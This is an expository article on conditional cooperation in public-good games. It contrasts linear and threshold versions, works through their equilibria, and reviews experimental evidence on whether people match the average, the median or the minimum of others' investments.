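# Conditional cooperation in threshold public-good games: matching the average of others' investments

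## The linear game, the threshold game and what counts as a good outcome

In a public-good game, each member of a group decides privately how much to invest in something that benefits all members equally, whether or not they invested. Game theorists use the game to work out when self-interested players would invest, and experimental economists have people play it for money to see when they actually invest.

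Many people in these experiments are conditional cooperators, meaning that they invest more when the others invest more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, developed a direct way of measuring this pattern. The term is broad enough to cover both someone who adds one unit for every five that the others add and someone who matches the others exactly.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, single out one exact version of average matching, the floor-of-average rule, under which a player invests the average of what the others invest, rounded down to a whole number. If three other players invest 3, 3 and 2, their average is about 2.67, so the player invests 2. The theorem behind the rule is about the linear game, where every unit invested brings the same return. Its proof does not extend to the many real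 projects that deliver nothing until total investment reaches a threshold. The threshold game needs its own analysis because the two games differ in what a selfish player should do and even in whether more investment is better.

### The linear game

There are n players, and player i invests a whole number of units a_i, from 0 up to some maximum H. The payoff is

$$u_i = \lambda \sum_j a_j - a_i, \qquad \text{with } \tfrac{1}{n} < \lambda < 1.$$

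The parameter λ (lambda) is the return that each player gets from each unit invested, whoever invested it. It lies between 1/n and 1, so a player who invests a unit gets back less than a unit, while the n players together get back more. This creates a conflict between the investor's interest and the group's. Outside these limits there is no conflict, because full investment is best for the investor too when λ is 1 or more, and investing is not worthwhile even for the group when λ is 1/n or less.

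In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, four participants each had 20 tokens to keep or invest in a common project, and λ was 0.4. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used the same numbers. Each participant earned 20 − a_i + 0.4 × (sum of investments). The constant 20 does not affect comparisons between choices. If each player either invests all 20 tokens or keeps them all, the earnings are as follows.

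| Players who invest 20 | Each investor earns | Each non-investor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

When all four invest everything, the project holds 80 tokens and everyone earns 32. A lone free-rider (a player who invests nothing no matter what the others do) keeps 20 tokens, collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the others' investments and earns 44. The other three each drop to 24.

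In every row, a player who switches from investing 20 tokens to investing nothing gains 12 tokens, whatever the other three invest, because each token invested costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4. Investing nothing is therefore a dominant choice, meaning that it is best against every possible combination of the others' investments, so a player who cares only about money does not need to guess what the others will do. The only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone, is for everybody to invest nothing.

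An outcome is socially optimal when it maximizes the sum of all players' payoffs. In the linear game, this happens when everyone invests all their tokens, because each token invested returns a total of 1.6 tokens to the four players, a net gain of 0.6. Four selfish players invest nothing and end up with 80 tokens in total, instead of the 128 they would earn by investing everything.

### The threshold game

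Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, gives two examples of a different kind of project: friends pooling money for a party none of them could afford alone, and countries cutting emissions to keep warming below a critical level. Half the money for the party does not buy half of the benefit. In a threshold public-good game each player receives a fixed benefit V if the total investment reaches the provision threshold T, and otherwise receives nothing:

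$$u_i = \begin{cases} V - a_i & \text{if } \sum_j a_j \ge T, \\ -a_i & \text{if } \sum_j a_j < T. \end{cases}$$

In one example, four players can each invest from 0 to 5 units, with T = 12 and V = 8. The good is worth 4 × 8 = 32 to the group and requires 12, so the group is better off providing it. The players can raise up to 20, which is enough. Units above 12 are lost, which is the usual arrangement in experiments according to Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021). Their paper, *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, analyses this kind of game with whole-number investments.

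What a selfish player should do now depends on the other three.

| Total invested by the other three | Best investment | Resulting payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 to 15 | 0 | 8 |

If the others invest 6 or less in total, even an investment of 5 leaves the group short of the target, so any investment is wasted. If they invest 7 to 11, the player gains by making up the difference, which is at most 5, because the benefit is 8. If they invest 12 or more, they have already reached the target and the player has no reason to add anything. Investing nothing is therefore no longer dominant. Selfish interest still does not produce conditional cooperation, because once the target is within reach, the best investment falls by one unit for each further unit the others invest.

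The pure equilibria, in which players do not randomise, follow from the table. If the total is above 12, anyone who invested could take back a unit and the group would still have the good. If the total is between 1 and 11, anyone who invested gets nothing for it and would do better to invest nothing. So the total in equilibrium must be 0 or 12. Zero is an equilibrium because no player can raise 12 units alone. Every split that adds up to 12 is also an equilibrium, because a player who withdrew a unit would save 1 and lose 8, and a player who added one would waste it. There are 125 such splits, counting two splits as different when the same amounts come from different players. Alberti and colleagues give the general condition that the investments sum to T and nobody invests more than V.

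All 125 splits give the group the same sum, 32 − 12 = 20, but divide it very differently. If everyone invests 3, everyone gets 5. If three players invest 4 and the last invests nothing, they get 4 each and the last player gets 8. With investments of 5, 5, 2 and 0, the payoffs are 3, 3, 6 and 8. So the players have to settle, usually without talking, whether to aim for the target and who invests how much. Feige classes the threshold game as a coordination problem for this reason. Players still want to free-ride, since each would like to invest nothing while the others invest 4. But a player who stops investing when everyone else invests 3 goes from 5 to 0, whereas in the linear game stopping always raises the player's payoff.

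In two of the equilibria, all players invest the same amount, either nothing or T/n, which is 3 in the example. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, suggest that this symmetry may make these equilibria focal points, outcomes that people settle on without communicating because they stand out.

The equal split is much better for everyone than all investing nothing, but it is fragile. If one player invests 2 instead of 3, the total is 11, nobody gets the benefit, and the payoffs are −3, −3, −3 and −2. A player who merely suspects that the others will invest a total of 6 or less should invest nothing. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, note the same weakness in a six-player game played over ten rounds, where one player investing too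 little can make it sensible for the others to stop investing.

### Refunds and the step return

A refund is a rule that returns investments when the group misses the threshold. With a full refund, each player's payoff after a failure is 0 instead of −a_i. Feige also allows partial refunds, which return a fixed fraction of each player's investment.

In the example, a full refund leaves the 125 successful equilibria in place but raises the number that miss the target from one to 227. Suppose everyone invests 2. The total is 8, and no single player can lift it to 12, because going from 2 to 5 adds only 3. Without a refund, each player would cut back to 0 and save 2 units. With a refund there is nothing to save, so nobody has a reason to move and the situation is an equilibrium. But in any of these 227 equilibria, a player could also change their investment without losing anything. Cadsby and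 Maynes point out that a player who invests alone loses money without a refund but loses nothing with one. They therefore expected refunds to encourage investment. Experiments support this only in part. Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, found that a refund helps only when endowments are small relative to the threshold, and Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found only a weak effect in a game that combines linear returns with a threshold bonus.

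The step return is the group's total benefit divided by the threshold, nV/T, which is 32/12 or about 2.67 in the example. A step return above 1 means that the good is worth more to the group than it costs. It also means that an equal share of the cost, T/n, is less than V, so each player gains from an equal split.

The nearest counterpart to the step return in the linear game is nλ, which is 1.6 in the laboratory case. The comparison is limited because nλ is the return on each unit, while the step return is an average over the whole sum. In the threshold example, the first eleven units return nothing and the twelfth returns 32.

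### Reacting to the others, and three meanings of "threshold"

A reaction function is a rule that gives a player's investment for every combination of the others' investments. Examples are "always invest nothing", the floor-of-average rule, and "invest 3 if the others together invest at least 9, and otherwise nothing". A set of investments is a fixed point if each player invests what their reaction function prescribes, given the others' investments. If all four players in the threshold example use the 9-unit rule, there are two fixed points. In one, everyone invests 3, because the other three together invest 9. In the other, everyone invests nothing, because the other three invest nothing.

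That rule contains a number that people might well call a threshold, and it is not T. Writers on these games use the word for three different quantities:

- The provision threshold T is the total that the group needs, 12 in the example. It is a fact about the project and is the same for everyone.
- A trigger level is the amount that others must invest before a particular player joins in. It is 9 in the rule above, and it can differ from player to player. Someone who set it at 12 would pay only once the money was no longer needed.
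- A parameter cut-off is a value at which the character of the game changes, such as the limits 1/n and 1 on λ.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a collective-risk game that has both a provision threshold and a cut-off probability. Six players must together raise 120 units of money, the provision threshold T. If they fail, with probability p they lose whatever they kept. Equilibria that reach the target exist only if p is at least T divided by the players' combined endowment. When each player starts with 40 units, this cut-off is 120/240, or 0.5.

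Gudmundsson and Hougaard also use a cut-off, calling a linear game high-risk when λ is below H/(nH − 1). In such a game, a player who invests the maximum makes a loss if just one other player holds back a single unit. With four players and 20 tokens each, the cut-off is 20/79, or about 0.25, so the usual laboratory game with λ = 0.4 is not high-risk.

### Safe for the player, optimal for the group

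A player's maxmin payoff is the highest payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. In the linear game it is 0, or 20 tokens including the endowment, because investing nothing guarantees that amount and any investment leaves the player with less if the others invest nothing. It is also 0 in the threshold game without a refund, for the same reason.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard call a reaction function safe if it never leaves its user below the maxmin payoff, whatever the others invest. In the threshold example, "always invest 3" is not safe, because the others may invest too little and the player then loses 3. "Invest 3 if the others invest at least 9" is safe, because the player invests only when the total will reach the threshold. The same rule with a trigger level of 6 is not safe, because the others may invest exactly 6, in which case the total is only 9 and the player loses 3.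 With a full refund, every reaction function in the example is safe, because the player gets the money back if the project fails and gains at least 8 − 5 = 3 if it succeeds.

This safety depends on the player being able to react. A person who must choose at the same time as the others, and who expects 9 from them but gets 8, loses 3 units however sensible the rule was. Gudmundsson and Hougaard have in mind players who commit to their rules in advance through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold deposits and make the resulting investments automatically.

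Safety is a property of one player's rule and a poor guide to how well the group does. Four players who always invest 3 reach their target every time, although none of their rules is safe, while four free-riders all use safe rules and get nothing.

Adding a threshold also changes the social optimum. In the linear game, it is the single outcome in which everyone invests the maximum. In the threshold example, it is any outcome with a total investment of exactly 12, whether the players split it equally or two of them contribute most of it. Investing more than that is wasteful. If all four invest 5, the group's payoff falls from 20 to 12. Chessa, Chessa and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality*, observed this kind of waste in a two-player threshold game built around a recycling task. Pairs who had briefly met as avatars beforehand did better as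 a pair than those who had not, because they wasted less effort above the threshold.

The floor-of-average theorem does not cover the threshold game. In their analysis of investment games, Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that when all players invest the same amount, a higher amount is always better for each of them. The linear game meets that condition. With four players and λ = 0.4, each player gains 0.6 units when everyone invests one more unit. In the threshold example, equal investments of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give each player 0, −1, −2, 5, 4 and 3. Players are worse off if they all invest 2 than if they all invest 0, and going from 3 to 5 lowers each player's payoff by 2 units because the extra investment brings no benefit.

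## Measuring how investment responds to the average of others

A player who invests 8 tokens in an ordinary round of the linear game may expect the others to average 8 and want to match them, or may expect them to average 16 and want to give half as much. We can't tell which from the investment alone, because it depends on both what the player expects and how the player wants to respond. Fischbacher and colleagues separated the two by having each participant state an investment for every average the others might reach.

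### The contribution table

The participants read the rules of the four-player game and correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs. Each then made two decisions, with no time limit and without seeing what anyone else had done. The first was the unconditional choice, an ordinary investment between 0 and 20 tokens. The second was the contribution table, which had a row for each possible average of the other three players' investments, rounded to a whole number. The participant entered an investment in each of the 21 rows.

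One participant then threw a four-sided die to determine which decisions took effect. In each group, the member whose number came up invested according to their table, and the other three invested their unconditional amounts. Suppose those three chose 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the fourth member invests the amount in row 6 of their table. If that amount is 5, the project holds 23 tokens and the fourth member earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2.

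Because the die could pick anyone and the average could take any value, any entry in the table could cost the participant money. The others' investments were already fixed when the table applied, so a participant who cared only about earnings would write 21 zeros. Participants also knew they would play only once, so those who entered larger investments for higher averages could not have been trying to build a reputation.

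The unconditional choice is harder to interpret because, as Fischbacher and colleagues point out, even a selfish player might invest something to get a conditional cooperator to invest more. With λ = 0.4, this plan is unprofitable against someone who matches exactly. One extra token raises the rounded average by at most 1, so the matcher adds at most one token, and the selfish player gets back at most 0.8. The plan is profitable only against someone whose table rises by two tokens or more from one row to the next.

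Rounding to the nearest token matters because the floor-of-average rule rounds down. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2025) gives an example in which the other three players invest 0, 9 and 20. Their average is 9.67, so row 10 of the table applies. Somebody who matches that row exactly invests 10, but somebody who follows the floor-of-average rule invests 9. With three other players, the two rules differ by one token whenever the average is two thirds above a whole number. Participants cannot choose to round down in the table, so the experiments identify people who match the average to the nearest token rather than people who follow the floor-of-average rule. The table also doesn't show how the others' investments are spread around their average.

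### How many people match, and how closely

Fischbacher and colleagues ran their experiment in Zurich with 44 students, none of them economists. Half (22) were conditional cooperators. Thirteen were free-riders, who entered zero in all 21 rows. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which their investments on average stayed close to the others' up to about 10 tokens and then fell as the others invested more. The other three fitted none of these patterns.

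Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched exactly. The rest mostly departed from matching in their own favour, and 11.9% of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this conditional cooperation with a "self-serving bias", and they expect it to make investment fall when people play repeatedly.

They plotted the average table but did not fit a slope to it. Li and Noussair fitted one for the participants they classed as conditional cooperators in every group size they tried, and found that these people invested between 0.76 and 0.80 tokens more for each extra token in the others' average. The slope is lower across all participants, including free-riders. It was about 0.5 in an experiment in Prague, discussed below.

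A participant usually needs only a clearly positive rank correlation between their table entries and the others' average to be classified as a "conditional cooperator". Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2020), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, draw on their earlier re-analysis of six experiments, which shows how much participants with this label differ. The experiments used the Zurich rules and had 551 participants in four countries. The most common strategy was writing zero in every row (86 participants), followed by exact matching (44). No other table was nearly as common, and 381 participants filled in a table that nobody else had chosen.

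The three economists measured the distance between any two of these tables by adding up the differences row by row, then used a clustering algorithm to group similar tables. One cluster, the strong matchers, had 39% of the participants and centred on exact matching. Another, the weak matchers, had 19% and centred on investing one token for every two that the others invested. A further 26% were in a cluster centred on zero. Strong matchers also made larger unconditional investments, which the algorithm did not use, averaging 10.0 tokens compared with 8.2 for weak matchers. So in these experiments about 8% of people matched the average exactly and perhaps four in ten came reasonably close, considerably fewer than the share of conditional cooperators suggests.

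In *Conditional Cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found the original pattern "by-and-large stable". Conditional cooperation was the most common type, free-riding was frequent, and very few people invested a substantial amount regardless of what others invested. According to Li and Noussair, the share of conditional cooperators in these studies ranges from 40.7% to 77.6%, with a mean of 61.7%.

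The share of people who match the average exactly has varied more between studies. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 10% of the 845 participants in a Lausanne experiment matched exactly. In *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), 42.6% of the 265 respondents to an online questionnaire in Hungary did.

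| Sample | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Of all participants, exact matchers | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, Zurich | 44 | 50% | 9% | 30% |
| Six experiments pooled by Fallucchi and colleagues | 551 | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| Li and Noussair, groups of four | 66 | 48% | – | 18% |
| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* | 845 | 76% | 10% | 10% |
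| *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* | 265 | 80% | 43% | 7% |

The Hungarian respondents were not playing for money, so matching cost them nothing, which is probably a large part of the explanation. It may not be the whole explanation, because Fischbacher and colleagues had their participants fill in a second, hypothetical table after the experiment and got almost identical answers. However, people who have just completed a paid table may repeat their answers.

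*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* also objects to the label, because someone who consistently gives less than the others should not count as a cooperator. It instead reserves the word "cooperator" for people who at least match the others, and calls those who never exceed the others' average "conditional free riders". Conditional free riders made up 13.6% of the respondents, and the older scheme would have counted most of them as cooperators. Whichever name is used, the distinction matters for average matching, because investments that are always half the others' average and investments that always equal it correlate equally well with that average but affect a group very differently.

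Group size seems to have little effect on how people respond to others' investments. Li and Noussair had each of their 66 participants fill in a table for groups of two, four and eight, with λ at 0.7 throughout. The share of conditional cooperators was 45% in pairs and 48% in both larger groups, and 44 participants were the same type at all three sizes. Unconditional investments rose from 4.9 tokens in pairs to 7.2 in groups of eight. Since the tables barely changed, Li and Noussair infer that conditional cooperators expected others to invest more in larger groups. Because λ was constant, each token invested was worth more in total to a larger group (1.4 tokens in a pair, 5.6 in a group of eight), so the experiment does not separate the effect of group size from that of the gains from cooperating.

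### Why people fill in rising tables

A rising table might reflect a wish to repay others, to do as they do, or to avoid earning more than they do. It might also reflect a mistake, because someone who wrongly believes that investing becomes more profitable when the others invest more will fill in a rising table out of pure self-interest. Burton-Chellew and colleagues raised this possibility in 2016, and *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* notes that many participants mistake the linear game for one in which the best choice depends on what the others invest, as it does in a threshold game.

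One way to test for such mistakes is to replace the other players with computers. Investing a token alongside three computers benefits nobody, so a participant who understands the game has no reason, selfish or social, to invest any. Two early experiments of this kind found the usual mix of types, but they had only 40 and 72 participants, whose choices could be compared only with other researchers' results for human groups.

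In the Lausanne experiment, each participant filled in one table for human groupmates and another for computerised ones, which would invest random amounts. Before the computer version, participants had to click a button confirming that they understood they were in a group "with the computer only". The results were similar, with 76% of participants cooperating conditionally with humans and 69% with computers. Exact matching fell from 10% to 8%, and average investment from 6.8 tokens to 6.0. Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with humans and invested nothing with computers, the pattern expected from people who understand the game and care about the others.

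The layout of the table does not explain this result. Some participants received a table already filled with zeros, so investing in the computers' project took effort as well as money. Even so, 58% of them changed the entries to make the table conditionally cooperative.

The 7% figure is best read as a lower bound on the share of participants with social motives. To be counted, a participant had to write zero in all 21 rows of the computer table, which would exclude someone who cared about others but slightly misunderstood the payoffs. Of those who invested anything with humans, only 24% gave the same 21 answers for computers, so most did respond to whether the others were human, though the average difference was small.

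Defenders of the social interpretation can say that people cooperate out of habit, even with machines, or that participants did not believe the other players were computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* answers that both objections also count against the social interpretation. If habit governs what people do with computers, it may also govern what they do with strangers in a laboratory, and participants who distrust the experimenter may equally suspect that their supposed human partners are machines. This seems right, but it leaves open how much of the matching is a mistake.

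The Prague experiment tried to measure that. Its 191 students were in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a λ of 0.75. Every student filled in four tables, in varying order. The tables looked alike, but the "average" at the head of each row referred to something different in each table. Each change removed one possible reason for matching.

| What the average referred to | Reasons for matching that remain | Slope of the average table | Conditional cooperators |
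|---|---|---|---|
| Investments that the groupmates chose | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Groupmates' investments, copied from the choices of people outside the group | Conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Groupmates' investments, drawn at random by a computer | Inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.440 | 52.9% |
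| Random numbers unrelated to anyone's investment | Residual factors | 0.322 | 40.8% |

In the second table, the groupmates had not chosen their own investments, so the participant had no kindness to repay, but the investments still reflected human decisions that the participant might want to imitate. In the third table, there were no human decisions to imitate, but a high average still meant that the groupmates had paid more and would end up poorer than the participant. This gives anyone who dislikes being better off than others a reason to invest. In the fourth table, the average carried no information, so any slope must come from residual factors, mainly confusion and anchoring, the tendency to shift one's answer towards an irrelevant number.

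Subtracting each slope from the one above it gives the share due to each cause. Reciprocity accounts for less than 1% of the original slope, conformity for about a tenth, inequality aversion for about a quarter, and residual factors for about two thirds. This method assumes that the effects of the causes add up. The label "inequality aversion" may also be too narrow, because a participant who follows a rule such as "put in what the others put in" might apply it even to investments set by a computer, and would stop only when the number no longer described the group.

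Students who saw the meaningless numbers first had a steeper slope (0.473) than the sample as a whole, which suggests that the slope did not arise because students had filled in several similar tables and stopped reading the instructions. The experimenters also ran a second version, with clearer instructions and a quiz, in which 60 new participants filled in only the first kind of table and 60 others only the last. In this version, residual factors accounted for 59% of the slope, and for 45% among participants who answered every quiz question correctly. These estimates are rough because the samples were smaller, with standard errors of 13 to 14 percentage points. Some participants may have guessed that the experimenters wanted to see rising entries, which would explain only about a fifth of the slope in the meaningless table, judging by estimates of such effects from other experiments.

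Confusion and anchoring probably produce around half of the response to the average of others' investments in this kind of experiment, and somewhat less among people who understand the instructions well.

Fallucchi and colleagues tested whether people who match closely pay attention to the payoffs. They had 148 participants fill in tables for the linear game and for three variants in which investing some tokens is profitable even for a selfish player. In one variant, the most profitable investment is always 7. If the others average 3, a player who matches them leaves both himself or herself and the others with less than if he or she had invested 7. Someone who matches out of confusion or as a blind rule of thumb would still invest 3.

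Most of the close matchers did not match when doing so would hurt everybody. Their typical table had the selfish optimum in those low rows and followed the others' investments roughly one for one above them. Only four of the 148 participants systematically made choices in all three variants that left everyone worse off. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that close matchers understand the incentives and follow a social norm of doing their share where this helps the group. They reject inequality aversion as an explanation because it would fit the tables only if these participants minded being ahead of the others but not behind, the opposite of what most experiments find.

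This is good evidence against the idea that close matchers ignore the payoffs, but it does not explain the computer results. The close matchers made up only 27% of the sample, so the finding is weak evidence about the many people whose tables rise more gently. And in Lausanne, exact matching was nearly as common with computers, where no norm of helping the group could apply, as with humans. Some of the disagreement may come from how the experimenters presented the choice. Fallucchi and colleagues had participants click on individual tokens, each labelled with what it would earn for the player and for the group. With this display, only 6% of the free-riders made a positive unconditional investment, compared with 22% in three earlier experiments, so it seems to have made the game easier to understand. Repeating the computer test with the same display would show how much of the matching remains.

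Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) collected contribution tables from 7,236 people in representative samples from six countries and measured each person's reciprocity by the slope of their table. The slope predicted how much people returned to a stranger who had sent them money, especially when the stranger had sent little, but the amount people gave away in a simple sharing task predicted this better. In *The Importance of Reciprocity*, Bartosch and Mischkowski expected conditional cooperation to be related to agreeableness or to honesty and humility, but found no relation to either in two studies with 521 participants.

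In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022), Baader, Gächter and colleagues varied the payoffs in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and the second sees the first's choice. Across eight versions of the game, the share of second players who cooperated only if the first had done so ranged from 27% to 48%, and more than 70% of participants changed strategy at least once. Conditional cooperation was more common when defecting gained the second player less and cost the first player more.

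Baader and colleagues acknowledge that selfish players who make random errors would produce the same pattern, because errors become rarer as they become more expensive. They therefore had other participants play 64 versions of the game, enough to estimate each second player's error rate and concern for the other player separately. About two thirds of the second players put a clearly positive weight on the other's payoff. This supports a social motive, but one that people trade off against its cost. Baader and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who cooperates conditionally in one game will also do so in another with different payoffs. A provision threshold changes the payoffs far more than their eight versions did.

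## Whether people match the mean or something else

Participants who fill in a contribution table learn only the average of the others' investments, so researchers can't tell from their answers whether they care about the average itself. Suppose three other players invest 2, 3 and 10 tokens. Someone who matches the mean invests 5, someone who matches the median invests 3, and someone who matches the minimum invests 2. All three might fill in identical contribution tables, because the row for an average of 5 covers both the case where everybody invested 5 and the case where one player invested 15 and the other two nothing. The floor-of-average rule describes real behaviour only if people respond to the mean.

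### The mean, the median and the minimum in the linear game

The economist Robert Sugden's 1984 theory of reciprocity gave a reason to expect people to match the minimum. It holds that people feel obliged to invest as much as the least generous of the others, unless that is more than they would like everyone to invest. Croson (2007), in *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, tested this theory against two rivals. Under commitment theories, people invest whatever they would most like everybody to invest, so the others' investments make no difference. Under theories of altruism, people care about how much the others have to consume, and they invest less when the others invest more because the project needs them less. Only reciprocity theory predicts that people invest more when the others do.

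Croson had 24 students in Arizona play two ten-round linear games in groups of four, with 25 tokens per round and λ at 0.5. Before each round they guessed how much the other three would invest in total, and they earned money for accurate guesses. For 22 of the 24, investment rose with the guess. On average, participants invested 0.20 tokens more for each extra token in the guessed total, or about 0.6 for each extra token in the guessed average. Investment also rose with the others' actual investments for 19 of 24 new participants who made no guesses and for 17 of 24 who changed groups every round.

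In a further experiment, 24 participants saw after each round what every groupmate had invested. Croson tested how well the minimum, median and maximum of the others' investments predicted a participant's own. A one-standard-deviation rise in the median went with 2.2 more tokens from the participant, compared with 1.3 for the minimum and 1.2 for the maximum. Only the median had a clear effect when all three were in one regression. This counts against Sugden's version of reciprocity, but it does not establish that people match the median rather than the mean. The median and mean had a correlation of 0.92, and Croson regards the comparison between them as inconclusive. The regressions also use the others' investments in the current round as a stand-in for what participants expected, although nobody could see those investments before choosing.

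*Reciprocity or community* (2021) reports that participants in an 80-round game in two countries also followed the mean of the others' previous investments. Their screens showed the other three players' total investment next to the individual amounts, which may have steered them towards the mean.

A cleaner test is to hold the mean of the others' investments constant and vary their spread. Cheung (2013), in *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment*, made this practical with a small game. Each of three players had 6 points and could invest 0, 2, 4 or 6 of them, with λ at 0.5. The other two players' investments could form only ten combinations, and each of 123 participants at an Australian university stated a response to all ten. Three pairs of combinations have the same mean but a different spread, so the test compares how the 41 conditional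 cooperators responded within each pair.

| Mean of the other two | More equal investments | Average response | Less equal investments | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.61 | 0 and 4 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 2.20 | 0 and 6 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 3.02 | 2 and 6 | 2.49 |

Participants invested less in every case when the others' investments were more unequal. In Cheung's regression, they added 0.55 points for each extra point from the lower investor and 0.28 for each extra point from the higher one. Someone who responded only to the mean would weight both investors equally, and someone who matched the minimum would ignore the higher investor.

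The standard model of inequality aversion predicts that people will match the minimum. Once a player has matched the lower investor, investing another point costs money and leaves the player poorer than that person, which outweighs the benefit of narrowing the gap with the higher investor. But the conditional cooperators' average response was above the minimum in all three unequal cases. Cheung mentions another explanation from a referee, that people may feel less bound by any norm when the others invest different amounts.

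People differ widely around these averages. In *Human cooperation in groups*, Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test in Groningen with 240 participants in groups of four. Leaving out the 22 who invested the same amount whatever the others did, 39.9% invested less when the others were more unequal, 25.2% invested more, and 20.2% went up in some comparisons and down in others. Only 14.7% gave the same response whenever the mean was the same, as a follower of the floor-of-average rule would. This test is strict, since a difference in any one of the three comparisons was enough to fail it. Those who invested more when the others were unequal were also more generous in general, having invested 72% more in ten earlier rounds than those who responded to inequality by investing less.

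Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2014), in *Conditioning on What?*, found that most conditional cooperators were guided mainly by the average, but that more of them followed the example of a low contributor than that of a high one. The mean is therefore a reasonable first approximation in the linear game, but it will tend to overpredict investment when some group members invest a lot and others very little.

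### When people see only the lowest investment

In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (2001), Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues let people adjust their investments while watching what the others did. Groups of five played ten 90-second rounds, with 50 tokens per player and λ set to one third. All tokens started in private accounts. Players in some groups could only add to their investments, while those in others could also take tokens back. Among the 50 participants who could see all five investments, average investment stayed fairly steady over the ten rounds in the groups that could only add tokens and fell in the groups that could withdraw them.

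In a second experiment, 100 participants saw only one number, either the lowest current investment in their group or the highest. For each extra token in that number, participants ended up investing about one token more if they saw the lowest investment and about half a token more if they saw the highest.

Players' investments would be related to the lowest or highest investment even if nobody reacted to it, because no one can invest less than the lowest or more than the highest. If players spread their investments evenly over the remaining range, the slope would be one half in both conditions. The slope of one for the lowest investment therefore suggests that players responded to it, but the slope of one half for the highest is weak evidence of any response. The experiment also can't show that people prefer to follow the minimum rather than the mean, because nobody saw the mean during a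 round.

Three of the five groups that were shown the lowest investment and could only add tokens eventually invested between 60% and 100% of their tokens. Their members generally stayed about one token above the lowest investment. That extra token was essential because the lowest investment would never have risen if everyone had only matched it.

The other two groups ended up investing less than 10%. In one of them, a player who wrote afterwards that he or she was following the dominant strategy invested nothing in seven of the ten rounds. A single free-rider keeps the minimum at zero, so people who stay close to the minimum have no reason to invest more. The free-rider has less effect on people who match the mean, because if three others invest 40 each and one invests nothing, the mean is still 30.

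### When the lowest investment sets the benefit

In the weakest-link game, the benefit to every player depends only on the smallest investment in the group. A simple version has the payoff

$$u_i = b \min_j a_j - a_i, \qquad \text{with } b > 1.$$

If b = 2 and the others again invest 2, 3 and 10, a player who invests 2 gets 4 − 2 = 2. Matching the mean of 5 gives 4 − 5 = −1, because the three extra units don't raise the minimum. Investing 1 lowers the minimum and gives 2 − 1 = 1. A selfish player always does best by matching the minimum, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to invest the same amount, whatever that amount is. Everyone does better at a higher common amount, as Gudmundsson and Hougaard's analysis requires.

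*Reciprocity, Matching and Conditional Cooperation in Two Public Goods Games* (Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer, 2005) compared behaviour in the linear and weakest-link games. Participants matched the others' contributions in the linear game, but matched the minimum in the weakest-link game. Evidently, people don't match the mean in every game. The comparison is less informative about their social motives, because matching the minimum is in a player's own interest in the weakest-link game, whereas in the linear game it is generous and costs the player money.

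### Matching only when it helps

Fallucchi and colleagues tested close matchers using the linear game and three variants. In all four games, participants responded to the average, and every token invested paid each group member 40p. The games differed only in what a token was worth to a player who kept it.

In the linear game, each token kept was worth £1. In the game that Fallucchi and colleagues call DOMINANT, each further token kept was worth less than the one before. The thirteenth earned 43p and the fourteenth 37p, while investing a token earned the player 40p, so a selfish player would keep 13 tokens and invest the other 7. In the remaining two games, the value of keeping tokens also depended on the others' investments. As the others invested more, it rose in SUBSTITUTES and fell in COMPLEMENTS.

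| Game | Selfish optimum if the others average 0 | Selfish optimum if they average 7 | What the typical close matcher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR | 0 | 0 | Matched throughout |
| DOMINANT | 7 | 7 | Stayed at 7, then matched above 7 |
| SUBSTITUTES | 9 | 7 | Fell from 9 to 7, then matched above 7 |
| COMPLEMENTS | 4 | 7 | Rose to 7 with the selfish optimum, then matched above 7 |

In the last three games, matching hurts everyone when the average is below 7. Above 7, it costs the matcher money but raises the group's total earnings.

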